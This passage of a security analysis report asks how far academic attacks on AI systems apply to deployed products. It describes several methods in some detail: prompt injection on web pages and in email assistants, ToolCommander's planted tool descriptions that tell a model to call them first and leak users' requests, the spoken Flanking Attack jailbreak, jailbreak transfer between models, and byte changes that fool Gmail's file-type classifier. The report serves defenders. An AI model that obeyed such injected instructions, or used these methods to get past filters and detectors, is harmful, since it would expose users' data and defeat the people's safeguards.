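This objection is weaker against Google's finding about the attacks published in 2025. Google knew what those prompts looked like, so it could have recognised copies, although its first filter may have discarded any that lacked a familiar phrase. A bigger problem is that the prompts had been public for at most 14 months when Google ran its last scan, less than half the time between the 2023 paper and the scam advertisement. Google would probably have found few copies in February 2026 even if criminals were going to adopt the prompts later.

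The evidence is therefore fairly good that, up to early 2026, few people were copying advanced injection attacks onto public web pages. These studies provide much less evidence about attacks on a particular company. A bank could use them to judge the risk to an assistant that browses the web, but they give it little reason to worry less about one that reads customers' email.

### How to tell which is true

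Researchers could estimate how many injections they are missing by searching the same pages in two different ways. One search could use familiar phrases, and the other could look for text that the page hides from human readers, whatever it says. If the searches find n₁ and n₂ injections, with m on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the phrase search finds 120 injections and the hidden-text search finds 80, with 40 found by both. The phrase search caught half of the injections that the hidden-text search found, so it probably caught about half of all injections, or about 240 in total. This estimate assumes that being found by one search doesn't make an injection more or less likely to be found by the other. It would still be too low if some attackers used ordinary wording in visible text, because both searches would miss those injections.

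The second search would be expensive. Khodayari and colleagues ruled out machine learning detectors because running them on more than a billion pages would cost too much. At a rate of one page in 124,000, a random sample of a million pages would contain only about eight injections of the familiar kind. Researchers would therefore need to concentrate on pages with hidden text, or on types of site where injections are more common, such as job listings.

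Decoys avoid the problem of wording. A security team could set up an email assistant with access to fake customer records and watch for attempts to send them out. The team would notice a successful attack from what the assistant did, even if the email looked innocent. But a decoy can't attract an attacker interested only in a particular bank unless that bank runs it.

The most direct test is to search old data for a new attack after researchers publish it. Cisco already runs each new signature over its stored prompts to see which harmless messages the signature would block. The same run could show whether anyone had used the attack before the paper came out. Many earlier matches would mean attackers already had the method and observers had missed it. If large numbers of matches appeared, but only after publication, attackers were probably copying the research. If almost none appeared for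 years, the sceptics would have a strong case for putting that paper aside.

Analysts would have to exclude the researchers' own tests, which might well be the first matches. They would also need signatures loose enough to catch reworded versions of the attack. Vendors with large stores of customer traffic are best placed to do this, and they could publish the dates and totals without revealing any customer's messages.

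## Do academic assumptions hold in deployed systems?

An attack that criminals have so far ignored may still be worth defending against if it would work outside the laboratory. Whether it would work there depends on its threat model. Researchers commonly assume that the attacker can obtain the model or its training data, see its outputs and send it many queries. They also tend to test the model by itself and leave it unchanged while they prepare the attack. Defenders can check each of these assumptions against their own systems.

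### What outsiders can reach

The broadest evidence on access comes from the survey of 271 practitioners by Grosse and colleagues. Between April and July 2023, they recruited, mostly through social media and online communities, people who worked directly with AI models or data. They excluded anyone who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. Many of the 43 questions in the anonymous questionnaire asked what a third party could see or change in one of the respondent's projects.

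The researchers compared the answers with the requirements of the six most studied attacks: poisoning, backdoors, evasion, model stealing, membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data) and attribute inference (working out a sensitive property of that data).

| Part of the system | Open to third parties | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
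| The model itself | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Inputs, so that outsiders can query the model | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| Outputs | 49.1% | 37% |

The most common arrangement, at 32.8 per cent, let outsiders send inputs and see outputs but nothing else. Another 25.1 per cent gave outsiders no access at all. Only 4.1 per cent of respondents had a system open to white-box evasion, which requires access to the model and a way to submit inputs. Dropping the requirement for model access raises the figure to 34.6 per cent. The rows don't add up to 100 per cent, partly because some respondents skipped questions.

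The next table compares the number of queries that respondents allowed with the number that published attacks needed.

| Queries | Respondents who allowed this many | Black-box evasion papers | Model-stealing papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
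| No limit | 15.6% | – | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers concentrate on a middle range of query counts that companies rarely allow. Comparing the table row by row exaggerates the mismatch, though, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system with no limit. Adding up the rows shows that between 24 and 29 per cent of the respondents' systems would allow that many queries, and about 44 per cent would allow a handful.

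Model stealing often takes many queries to the victim model. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found query budgets from under 10,000 to over a million. Few of the papers defined a threat model explicitly, so the reviewers had to infer most of the assumptions from the experiments. They think the most realistic attacker may be one who has images of the right kind but from a different source than the victim's, and they found little work on that case.

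Poisoning papers also tend to overestimate how much training data an attacker can alter. In 13 of 16 papers, the attacker altered between 10 and 30 per cent of it. Grosse and colleagues treated the share of data from public sources as the most an outsider could alter, and for fewer than 11 per cent of respondents was that share between 10 and 30 per cent. Even this limit is too high, since nobody controls all the public data that a company collects. However, 48.1 per cent of respondents took a model from someone else and trained it further, and an attacker who poisoned the original model wouldn't need access to the company's data.

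All six threat models in the survey matched at least one real system, so defenders can't dismiss any of the attacks entirely. But the attackers in many papers have more data, queries or knowledge than most companies give them.

The figures may understate what a determined attacker can reach. Grosse and colleagues grouped clients with employees, so someone who signs up as a customer may get more access than a third party. Respondents could also report only the routes they knew about. The averages are also of limited use to an individual defender. If a bank lets anyone query its model without limit, the fact that 36.5 per cent of respondents allow no queries does not make the bank safer.

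### Intrusion detection, where the gap is widest

A network intrusion detection system monitors traffic for signs of an attack. In versions based on machine learning, software groups packets into flows and calculates numbers that describe each flow, such as its duration, packet count and longest packet length. The model receives only these numbers, which are called features.

Most published attacks on ML-based network intrusion detection systems change the features directly, much as an attack on an image classifier changes pixels. But an outsider can only send packets, and many combinations of features match no traffic that anyone could send. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) explains the reasons in detail. Some features have only a few possible values. A flag is either 0 or 1, for example, so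 no real traffic could match an attack that raises it to 1.2. Other features depend on each other. An attacker can't make a flow last longer while shortening every gap between its packets unless they add packets, which changes other features. Some features describe the victim's replies, which the attacker doesn't control.

A change to a packet can be possible and still ruin the attack. Changing the destination address sends the packet to the wrong machine, and changing the contents may break the malicious command inside. The attacker has to find real packets that produce the desired features and still carry out the attack, usually without knowing which features the detector uses.

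Outsiders also get little feedback, because a detector normally sends its alerts to the network's administrators. An attacker who had broken in far enough to read those alerts could, as elShehaby and Matrawy point out, try variations until one worked, and so would not need gradients.

They also tested what happens when the detector changes. They built three detectors, computed attacks with full access to each, then retrained the detectors on a mix of new and older traffic. The table shows each detector's accuracy against projected gradient descent, the many-step version of the basic gradient attack.

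| Detector | Before the attack | Attacked the same day | After one retraining | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 99.7% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| Convolutional neural network | 99.7% | 58.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Support vector machine | 99.8% | 15.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Retraining helped, even though the new training data contained no examples of the attack, because it moved the boundary between what the model accepts and what it flags. The attacker had calculated the smallest change needed to cross the old boundary, and that change no longer worked.

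The recovery was incomplete, however. After two retrainings, the simple neural network still missed about 14 per cent of malicious traffic, compared with almost none before the attack. The experiment also covered only three days of traffic from a 2018 dataset, and each attack targeted a single version of the detector.

Researchers often knowingly give the attacker more access than a real one would have. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy call white-box access to machine-learning network intrusion detectors highly unrealistic but grant it anyway as a worst case. That is a sensible way to test a defence, but it doesn't help with triage, because an attack's success with full knowledge of the detector is poor evidence that it would work without any.

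Some recent attacks need much less. *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on detectors that drop suspicious traffic instead of only raising an alert. The attacker sends harmless packets, with the same sizes and timing as the planned attack, to a machine behind the detector. A reply means the packets got through, and silence means the detector blocked them. A program uses these results to learn how to modify the real attack packets so that the flow resembles ordinary traffic.

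The program usually needed between 1,000 and 2,000 probes, and the attack got past six research detectors more than 96 per cent of the time. Learning took about an hour, after roughly 75 hours of preparation on public traffic data, so retraining a detector once a day might not be often enough to stop the attack. But the attack depends on the detector continuing to drop packets without blocking the sender's address. Liu and colleagues argue that blocking addresses could cut off legitimate users who share them. That is true, but some companies will accept the risk.

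An attacker may not need feedback from the detector. Many industrial detectors count packets in fixed time periods. In *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026) slightly shifted the timing of an attacker's own packets so that some fell into a neighbouring period, which changed the counts. An attacker could really send every altered flow. The attack weakened detection of flows with many packets but made almost no difference to other kinds of flow. An attack that could query the detector succeeded more often.

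The gap between academic assumptions and deployed systems is still wide for attacks that edit features, but it is narrower for attacks on real packets. How well a paper's assumptions fit a company's own system depends largely on whether its detector blocks traffic or only reports it.

### Thirteen bytes and Gmail's malware scanner

The strongest evidence against the sceptics is an October 2025 study of Gmail. Gmail can't run its slowest malware scanners on every attachment, so it first checks for known malware, then identifies the file's type and sends it to a scanner for that type. One of the tools that identify file types is a neural network called Magika.

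*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, from Google and Google DeepMind, attacked Magika instead of the scanners. If Magika misclassified a malicious PDF as another file type, Gmail would send it to a scanner that doesn't check for malicious PDFs.

Google had published Magika's weights, and Gmail was using the same ones. The researchers suspected this and, with Gmail's permission, sent test files to check. They could then compute exact gradients for a model inside a large commercial email service, as could anyone who downloaded Magika. Few of the survey respondents offered this kind of white-box access.

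The attack adapts Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method from jailbreak research that uses gradients to shortlist promising changes to a text, tries them and keeps the best. The researchers used it to change bytes in a file, but only where this wouldn't break the file, such as in a comment. Magika reads just 1,536 bytes, from the beginning, middle and end of each file, so a small change can have a large effect. By changing at most 13 bytes, the researchers made Magika misidentify 90 per cent of test files in seven common formats. With no limit on the number of changed bytes, the attack always worked.

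That success rate applies only to Magika. The researchers tested Gmail as a whole with one malicious PDF, which they chose because popular antivirus scanners didn't recognise it. They also had to remove ".pdf" from its name, or Gmail would have sent it to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's classification. Gmail delivered the altered file to a second account that the team controlled. The file opened normally on one version of Linux, but on other systems the victim might have to restore the extension first. The test proves that the attack can work from start to finish, but it doesn't measure how often it would.

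The obvious remedy was to give Gmail a private, retrained version of Magika. Attackers would then have to compute the attack on a substitute model and hope it transferred to Gmail's. When the researchers trained a substitute on similar data from a different random starting point, attacks that changed 10 bytes transferred only 35 per cent of the time. Attacks transferred much more often when the researchers trained several substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them at once. With enough substitutes, the attack was almost as effective as one computed on the target model.

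This also limits what defenders can learn from elShehaby and Matrawy's experiment. They tested attacks computed for one version of a detector, and an attack designed to fool many versions might remain much more effective after retraining. The attacker would need suitable data, though. Google's team could collect 20 million files from public sources, but few outsiders have a comparable record of a company's private network traffic.

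The researchers then tried several other defences. Training the model on examples of the attack helped against small changes, but the strongest version reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99 per cent to below 90. They eventually settled on scrambling the file's bytes before the model reads them, using a secret key and one round of AES, a standard encryption method. One round leaves enough of the original pattern for the model to learn from, but an attacker without the key can't easily train a good substitute model.

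Against this version, an attacker who trained 512 substitute models and changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20 per cent of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and Google has deployed it in Gmail.

The fix removes the advantage that the public weights gave attackers, but it doesn't make Magika robust in general. Enough random changes can still fool the new version. An attacker also need not stop at fifty bytes. People would notice if half the pixels in a photograph were altered, but changes to the comments inside a PDF can go unnoticed because people rarely read them.

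### How language models change the comparison

Language models meet some academic assumptions much better than older systems do. Anyone can open a public chatbot, send it text and read the whole answer, although the provider may limit queries or close an account. The problem of impossible network traffic also mostly disappears, because the model receives the text that the attacker writes.

Many language models have public weights, so attackers can study them as closely as Google's team studied Magika. If a company builds its product on one of these models, the attacker has white-box access to the most important component. If the product uses a closed model, the attacker can prepare a jailbreak on an open one and hope it transfers to the closed one.

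Recent results on transfer vary widely. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports tests on 20 open models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. A jailbreak was more likely to transfer if it worked well on the first model and if the two models represented text in similar ways. The examples below fit that pattern.

| Source of the jailbreak | Where it transferred well | Where it transferred poorly |
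|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3.5-9B (61%) | Closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Qwen2.5-Max | DeepSeek R1 (up to 91%) | OpenAI's o4-mini |
| Vicuna-7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo (82%) | GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models |

The first row comes from *JailBound* (2026), which places Gemini models between the two extremes. The second is from *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2026), which credits OpenAI's stronger safety training for the difference. The third is from *TAO-Attack* (2026). Vicuna's developers trained it on people's conversations with ChatGPT, which may help explain why its jailbreaks worked so well on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The rows come from different tests, so their rates aren't comparable.

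A company that uses a leading closed model can therefore give less weight to a jailbreak tested only on small open ones. But it shouldn't treat a low transfer rate as protection. These experiments mostly measure what happens when an attacker sends a finished prompt to a new model. An attacker who can query that model can also revise the prompt after each refusal, as Nasr and colleagues did in their 2025 tests.

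Agents that read untrusted text give attackers another way in. To use EchoLeak, an attacker would have needed an employee's email address but no access to the model. However, someone who emails instructions to an assistant usually can't see how it responds, so they face the same lack of feedback as someone attacking an intrusion detector. If the assistant is a commercial product, such as Copilot, they can buy a copy to practise on. A bank's custom-built assistant would be harder to practise on, unless the bank also offered it to customers.

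Products also surround the model with safeguards that many experiments leave out. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to real systems, concludes that a deployment's design choices determine which threats apply to it. Testing the language model without Copilot's filters would have made the EchoLeak attack look easier than it was. But relying on those filters to stop the attack would have been a worse mistake, because it got past them. Tight permissions can still limit the damage when filters fail.

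Model updates are a less reliable obstacle to attackers. They can defeat an attack that depends on a model's exact weights, as retraining did in the intrusion detection experiment. But elShehaby and Matrawy expect retraining to have little effect on simple changes that attackers make without gradients. The same is probably true of a prompt injection in plain English, since a new version of a model is likely to share the old one's weakness. Updates can also be slow, as Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak was.

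### When to take a laboratory result seriously

A laboratory result deserves the most attention when attackers can practise on the real target or something very close to it. They can do this if the product contains a model with public weights, if the model is inside an app that anyone can download, or if they can buy the product themselves. Companies don't always know which of these apply. A bank that rents its email filter from a supplier should ask whether any part of it uses a public model, since even a small component such as Magika can be enough for attackers to practise on.

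The researchers should also have produced the attack in the form a real attacker would send, such as a packet, file or email, and checked that it still worked as an attack. A high success rate on real packets is a reason for the company to test its own detector, but if the researchers only altered features, that is a reason to wait for a follow-up paper.

A company's security team can judge assumptions about feedback and time more easily than outsiders can. If an attack needs 1,000 queries, the team can find out whether one outsider could send that many and see the answers without being noticed. It can also compare the time needed to prepare the attack with the time between model updates. Daily retraining may stop an attack that takes a week to compute for one version of a model, but it offers little protection against one that takes an hour or works on many versions.

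If the researchers tested only a model, the team still has to find out how the rest of its product affects the attack. The quickest way is usually to run the attack with every safeguard on, then turn them off one at a time. If a single filter is all that blocks the attack, the finding deserves more weight than the first run suggested, because an attacker may find a way around that filter.

Some assumptions fail only because of how a company has set up its system, and the company may change that later. A detector that now only raises alerts might start blocking traffic, which would give attackers the feedback they lacked. A bank that sets aside a paper because outsiders can't see its assistant's replies should reconsider the paper before the assistant starts answering customers directly.

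## What is lost between the paper and the alert

Defenders need to know a paper's assumptions to compare them with their own systems, but many never read the paper. They see a short summary, a catalogue entry or a score, and someone else has already decided what to leave out.

Cisco publishes summaries of this kind. In its threat roundup for February 2025, Cisco (2025) covered four pieces of research in two paragraphs each, with ATLAS identifiers and links to the sources. Adam Swanda, first author on Cisco's paper on rapid protection, wrote the roundup with a product marketing manager. Cisco's analysts also write fuller internal reports, so the roundup shows only what outsiders learn from Cisco. The entries on ToolCommander and the Flanking Attack summarise papers by outside academics.

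### ToolCommander and its best result

ToolCommander, an attack described in *From Allies to Adversaries* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), targets language models that can call outside tools, such as a service that looks up share prices. The paper divides such a system into three parts: a platform that lists the tools, a retriever that shortlists tools for each request, and a language model that chooses which of them to call. The attacker publishes a malicious tool and writes in its description that the model must call it before any other. If the model calls the tool, it passes the user's request to the attacker. The attacker can use stolen requests to build better malicious tools, which then report to the model that other tools aren't working.

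The attack fails unless the retriever shortlists the malicious tool. In the main tests, the attacker had full access to the retriever and used gradients to compute a string of odd words. Adding these words to the tool's description made it a closer match for the requests the attacker was targeting.

Cisco reports success rates "as high as 91.67%". This was the highest of 18 results for stealing requests, which covered three models, two retrievers and three topics. It came from GPT-4o mini with a general-purpose retriever and requests about stocks. The lowest was 13.77 per cent, and the median was about 46 per cent. With a retriever trained to choose tools, GPT-4o mini's rate on the same stock requests fell to 56.25 per cent.

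The stock test had only 48 requests, and the attack succeeded on 44 of them, or 91.67 per cent. The researchers had planted a malicious tool for each of 33 other stock requests, so an attacker would have to publish dozens of tools.

The researchers also tested the second stage of the attack, and only that stage, with an attacker who had no access to the retriever and pasted sample requests into the tool's description. In tests with GPT-4o mini and new requests, the specialised retriever shortlisted the malicious tool 5 to 26 per cent of the time, compared with 39 to 56 per cent when the attacker had full access.

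The more successful version of the attack, which uses computed descriptions, is also easier to detect. Wang and colleagues measured perplexity, or how poorly a language model predicts a piece of text. The average was 267 for tools with computed descriptions, 16 for those with pasted requests and 13 for ordinary tools. A filter for high-perplexity text could catch many of the stronger attacks but would probably miss the weaker ones. In one set of tests, a second defence, which randomly alters characters, reduced the rate at which the retriever shortlisted malicious tools from 99 to 42 per cent, but it also disrupted legitimate tools.

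Cisco's entry mentions neither defence. It also leaves out the paper's claim of 100 per cent success at disrupting other tools, which was helpful because that rate counts only cases in which the model had already called the malicious tool. In one test, the attack disrupted 98.75 per cent of those cases, but the model had called the malicious tool for only 34.48 per cent of requests, so the attack succeeded for about 34 per cent of all requests.

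### The Flanking Attack and its changing paper

The Flanking Attack is a spoken jailbreak. In *'Do as I say not as I do'* (2025), Chiu, Huang and colleagues hid a forbidden question among harmless ones, such as how to build a chair or wash your hands. They sent the questions to Google's Gemini as audio, with typed text that set up a fictional game. The attack's average success rate was 81 per cent, ranging from 67 to 93 per cent across seven kinds of forbidden content.

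Cisco gives the range correctly but describes the method as "voice modulation and context obfuscation", although Chiu and colleagues state that they didn't vary pitch, tone or speed. The confusion may have started with the paper's introduction, which mentions audio processing techniques. Cisco also omits the harmless questions, which are the main idea of the attack and probably the most useful detail for someone trying to detect it.

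*Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) described a voice-based jailbreak of a model that accepts several kinds of input nine months before Chiu and colleagues claimed theirs was the first. Cisco repeats their claim. The earlier attack used fictional stories to raise the average success rate from 3.3 to 77.8 per cent. Chiu and colleagues cited that paper and borrowed its storytelling. In their own tests, stories and typed instructions worked 57 per cent of the time without the flanking questions.

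The table compares the two papers with Cisco's entries.

| Detail | ToolCommander paper | In Cisco's entry? | Flanking Attack paper | In Cisco's entry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Publish tools; full access to the retriever for the best results | No | Send audio and text to the model | No |
| Models | GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B | Yes, but not all the sizes | Gemini | Gemini, plus GPT-4o as a model at risk |
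| Date | December 2024 | No | February 2025 | Only the roundup's month |
| Trials | 19 to 48 test requests per topic, three runs | No | 2,100 prompts | No |
| Judge of success | Automatic check that the tool received the request | No | Gemini, with some manual checks | No |
| Cost | One graphics card, no price | No | No price | No |
| Defences tested | Two | No | Gemini's own safeguards | In general terms |
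| Stated limits | Inspectors may spot the tools; needs a lightly vetted platform | No | English only; no changes to the voice | No |

The alert included the names of the attacks, their general purpose and the headline rates, but left out almost everything a defender would need to interpret those rates.

Following an alert's link to the paper may not recover the missing details. The Flanking Attack paper's address on the preprint server now leads to a rewritten version with a new title and a different list of authors. *'From Prompt to Perturbation'* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), as it is now called, tests six systems, including GPT-4o, and adds noise, echo and speed changes to the audio. A reader who checks Cisco's claims about voice modulation and GPT-4o against this version could conclude that Cisco had summarised the original accurately.

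The revised version's results also make the original ones harder to interpret. In the revised version, the full attack succeeds 81 per cent of the time against Gemini 1.5 Flash, but a text-based jailbreak without changes to the audio succeeds only 14 per cent of the time. In the original version, the attack reached 81 per cent without any changes to the audio. The prompts and judges differ between versions, so this doesn't prove that the first result was wrong, but a summary should record which version of a paper it describes.

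### When success rates can be compared

The top success rates in Cisco's two entries, 91.67 per cent and 0.93, are nearly equal but measure different things, so a defender can't use them to tell which attack is more dangerous. The first is the share of stock requests that reached a malicious tool. The second is the share of answers about illegal activities that broke Gemini's rules, as judged largely by Gemini itself.

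Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain when it makes sense to compare attack success rates. They treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as a medical trial estimates how likely patients are to survive. The probability of a successful attack depends on what counts as success, which harmful requests the attacker might make, and the conditions of the attack. A comparison makes sense only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each test measures its own probability accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues find mismatches in well-known jailbreak papers similar to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

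One mismatch is the number of attempts. Suppose two models each give in to 10 per cent of harmful requests on the first try. Model A has a 10 per cent chance of giving in to any request, while Model B always gives in to one request in ten and never to the others. If a researcher allows ten attempts and counts any success, the results are very different:

Model A: 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Model B: 10%

The models would look equally safe in a paper that reports one attempt, but Model A would look much worse if the paper reported the best of ten. Chouldechova and colleagues found a related effect when they changed a model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are. The average success rate for single attempts barely changed except at the highest temperatures, but individual prompts' chances of success changed a great deal.

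The judge can also distort the result. If a is the true success rate, t is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes, then:

measured rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)

An attack that works 30 per cent of the time would have a measured success rate of 41 per cent if the judge counted 90 per cent of real successes (t = 0.9) and 20 per cent of failures (f = 0.2) as successes. With f = 0.05, the measured rate for the same answers would be about 31 per cent.

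*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) shows that this problem affects real tests. It compares eight methods of judging harm on the same answers and finds that the choice of method and cutoff could change the success rate. In one comparison, it changed which model looked safer. The experiment covered only two models and two attacks. The paper also reviews 76 red-teaming papers and finds that researchers often took their definition of success from an earlier dataset or judge instead of stating one.

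The Flanking Attack paper also defines success unclearly. In one example, Gemini described a bank robbery but labelled the answer as fiction for entertainment. Chiu and colleagues counted this as a success, but wrote only that it "can be interpreted as a violation". Another judge might instead ask whether the plan would help a real robber.

Success is easier to check when an attack has a concrete goal. *GreyZone* (2026), a study of attacks on applications built around AI agents, separates progress from success. In one case, an attacker refined their requests but never obtained the password-like credential they wanted. In a banking test, an attack counted as a success only if the payment went through. By this standard, ToolCommander's thefts succeed, because the attacker receives the user's request. However, a request for a share price is much less sensitive than a customer's account details.

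Small tests also add uncertainty. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) repeats a warning from other research that small evaluations produce wide ranges and unreliable comparisons. With 44 successes in 48 requests, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 80 to 97 per cent. Wang and colleagues ran each test three times, but used the same requests and set the models to choose the most likely next word, so the repeats add little information. A larger test would narrow the range but wouldn't correct a judge that counts the wrong thing.

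Comparisons within one paper are usually safer. Using the same model and judge, Chiu and colleagues found that adding flanking questions raised the rate from 57 to 81 per cent. That is reasonable evidence that the questions helped, even if both rates are too high. But none of their four versions was a typed copy of the full attack, so the results don't show how much the voice contributed.

### What an ATLAS identifier leaves out

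Cisco labels the Flanking Attack, which is delivered as audio, AML.T0054 (LLM Jailbreak). It gives the same identifier to a method its own researchers developed with the University of Pennsylvania, in which a program uses the target model's responses to improve a jailbreak. A company might slow that program by limiting repeated attempts, but the limit would do little against someone who sends a finished recording once. The identifier also doesn't indicate which attack uses audio, which matters to a company whose filters read only typed text.

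ToolCommander has two identifiers in the roundup, one for denial of service and one for compromising a model's plug-ins. Neither covers the theft of users' requests, even though Cisco reports a 91.67 per cent success rate for that theft. Seven months later, MITRE added techniques for AI agents, including one for sending data out through an agent's tools. An analyst who searches for that technique today won't find Cisco's entry unless someone has relabelled it.

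Cisco's own taxonomy has a similar limitation. Chang and colleagues assign each technique to one attacker objective but acknowledge that techniques often serve several. A company that filters by objective could miss an attack filed under a different one.

Some attacks had no ATLAS entry at all. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, compared 11 major kinds of attack with the catalogue as it stood in mid-2025. They found five gaps:

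- attribute inference, which works out sensitive facts about people in the training data
- property inference, which works out facts about the training data as a whole
- prompt stealing, which recovers someone else's prompt
- adversarial fine-tuning, which uses further training to make a model misbehave
- Rowhammer, which corrupts a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing nearby memory cells

ATLAS has grown quickly since then, so some of these gaps may have closed. Other catalogues already cover some of them. NIST has an entry for property inference, and OWASP's 2026 list includes fine-tuning that removes safety behaviour. A company that checks only ATLAS could wrongly assume that an attack without an identifier isn't a recognised threat.

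ATLAS identifiers have one advantage over a written summary because they stay the same when names change. AML.T0024.002 was called Extract ML Model in the Japanese guide and is now called Extract AI Model, but readers of a report with the old name can still use the identifier to find the right entry. Identifiers are useful for finding related material, but they are a poor description of what an attacker did.

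### Hashes for files, but not for prompts

Reducing a threat to a hash loses very little information when the threat is a particular file. A company can automatically check every model it downloads against the hashes of known malicious files, without knowing how the malware works.

Any change to a file gives it a new hash, so Krawczyk and colleagues at the telecommunications company Orange suggest similarity hashing, which gives similar files similar fingerprints. A computer can compare two fingerprints by counting the positions where they differ. For example, 10110010 and 10110110 differ in one position out of eight, which suggests that the files are closely related. Malware analysts already use such methods, and researchers could adapt them to a model's weights or structure.

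The method would probably work better for malware hidden in a model file than for a backdoor in the model itself. A backdoored copy of a popular model may resemble the clean original more closely than it resembles any known malicious model. A similarity search could then flag the original or miss the copy, depending on the company's cutoff.

Network addresses need more context. The Orange team reproduces four addresses from an investigation of malicious models uploaded by one Hugging Face user. One belongs to an education and research network in Sri Lanka and another to a South Korean research institute, and neither has a recorded attack date. The last recorded attack from a third was in 2019. A company that blocked all four could cut off legitimate researchers and gain little protection. The team's table includes owners and dates, but a company that received only the addresses through a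 feed would not see these problems.

Prompts have no useful equivalent of a file hash. A signature for the Flanking Attack might match questions about chairs and washing hands, but the attacker could ask about cakes instead. The arrangement of the questions identifies the attack, and a fixed pattern can't easily describe that arrangement.

Defenders mostly share prompts as datasets for testing and training filters. Krawczyk and colleagues report that HiddenLayer rated 11 of these datasets and recommended only four. HackAPrompt has about 602,000 prompts but no labels showing which are attacks. Another dataset labels some prompts harmless even though they may produce toxic answers. A filter trained on such data would also learn the errors in it.

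### Why severity scores fit some attacks badly

A CVE record works best when one supplier owns a product and can release a fix. EchoLeak met these conditions because Microsoft ran the service and could repair it. ToolCommander is a poor fit for a CVE record because three different companies might run the tool platform, the retriever and the language model, and each could argue that its own part works as designed.

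It isn't clear what would count as fixing a jailbreak. If Google retrained Gemini and the Flanking Attack's success rate fell from 81 to 20 per cent, the model would be safer but still vulnerable. A CVE record normally lists which versions have the flaw and which don't, so it isn't well suited to recording a partial improvement.

CVSS also leaves out how often an attack works. Under version 3.1, a flaw that anyone can exploit over a network to obtain a limited amount of data scores 5.3 if attackers can expect repeatable success. The score drops to 3.7 if success depends on conditions outside their control. There is no option in between, so an analyst would have to choose one of the two for an attack that works half the time.

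OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System project aims to adapt these scores. It starts with a CVSS score and accounts for features of an AI agent, such as how independently it acts, what tools it can use and whether it keeps memories. This addresses a gap, but an academic paper can't supply these details for a particular company. A bank would have to score its own assistant, and a vendor that published one score for everybody would leave out the information the system was meant to add.

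Krawczyk and colleagues describe another proposal, which rates impact on seven levels, from normal operation to full control by the attacker. This scale suits AI systems better than labeling them either vulnerable or fixed, but defenders would still need to know how likely the attack is to succeed and what access it requires.

### What companies don't send back

Information also gets lost on the way from companies to researchers. A vendor may know which published attacks appear in its customers' traffic, and a bank may know which ones got past its filters, but neither has much reason to publish what it knows.

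Public collections are incomplete. According to Krawczyk and colleagues, the AI Incident Database had 5,499 reports covering 1,366 incidents by March 2026. Contributors usually fill in basic facts, such as the date and the organisation involved, but often skip the fields for the technical cause or the attacker's intent. Researchers can therefore learn that a system failed but not whether anyone attacked it. The AI Vulnerability Database, which collects weaknesses in AI systems, is much smaller. Its website showed 40 vulnerabilities and ten reports, and none of the reports was from 2024.

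Two schemes are meant to help companies share more information. MITRE launched AI Incident Sharing in October 2024 so that organisations could report attacks and accidents involving AI and exchange anonymised details. In July 2025, the US government's AI Action Plan proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI threats among critical industries such as energy and banking.

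Both plans mainly serve defenders. A bank that receives a warning from another bank may be able to act on it immediately, but an academic outside the group may never see it. Anonymizing reports makes companies more willing to share them, but it can also remove the details researchers need most, such as whether the attacker used a published method.

Researchers could learn a lot from a few facts that don't identify anyone: the type of system, how the attacker reached it, whether the method matched a published one, and which defence stopped it. If several companies reported malicious tools with pasted descriptions but none with computed ones, researchers would know to spend more time on the simpler version of ToolCommander. Without such reports, they will probably keep testing the version with the highest success rate.

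### Which omissions would change a decision

A summary has to leave things out. Cisco describes its roundup as a selection of noteworthy research, names its sources and links to them. A security manager can read all four entries in a few minutes and open the papers that seem relevant. Adding the type of graphics card or the number of optimisation steps to every entry would help nobody. Some errors are harmless too. Cisco credits ToolCommander to three Chinese universities, when its authors are affiliated with a laboratory, a research institute and one university, but no defender would act differently because of that.

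The defence of short summaries is weaker when the missing facts determine whether a reader needs to open the paper at all. It also doesn't excuse details that the summary gets wrong, such as the voice modulation. These omissions and errors could lead to different decisions:

| Missing or misleading detail | How it could change a defender's decision |
|---|---|
| ToolCommander needs a platform that accepts malicious tools | A company that uses only tools it has checked can give the attack low priority |
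| The best rates require full access to the retriever | A company with a private retriever should expect lower rates, but one using a public retriever shouldn't |
| Odd text gives away the stronger version | A company can try a cheap filter before buying a new product |
| The original Flanking Attack paper tested only Gemini | A company using another model should run its own test before relying on the rate |
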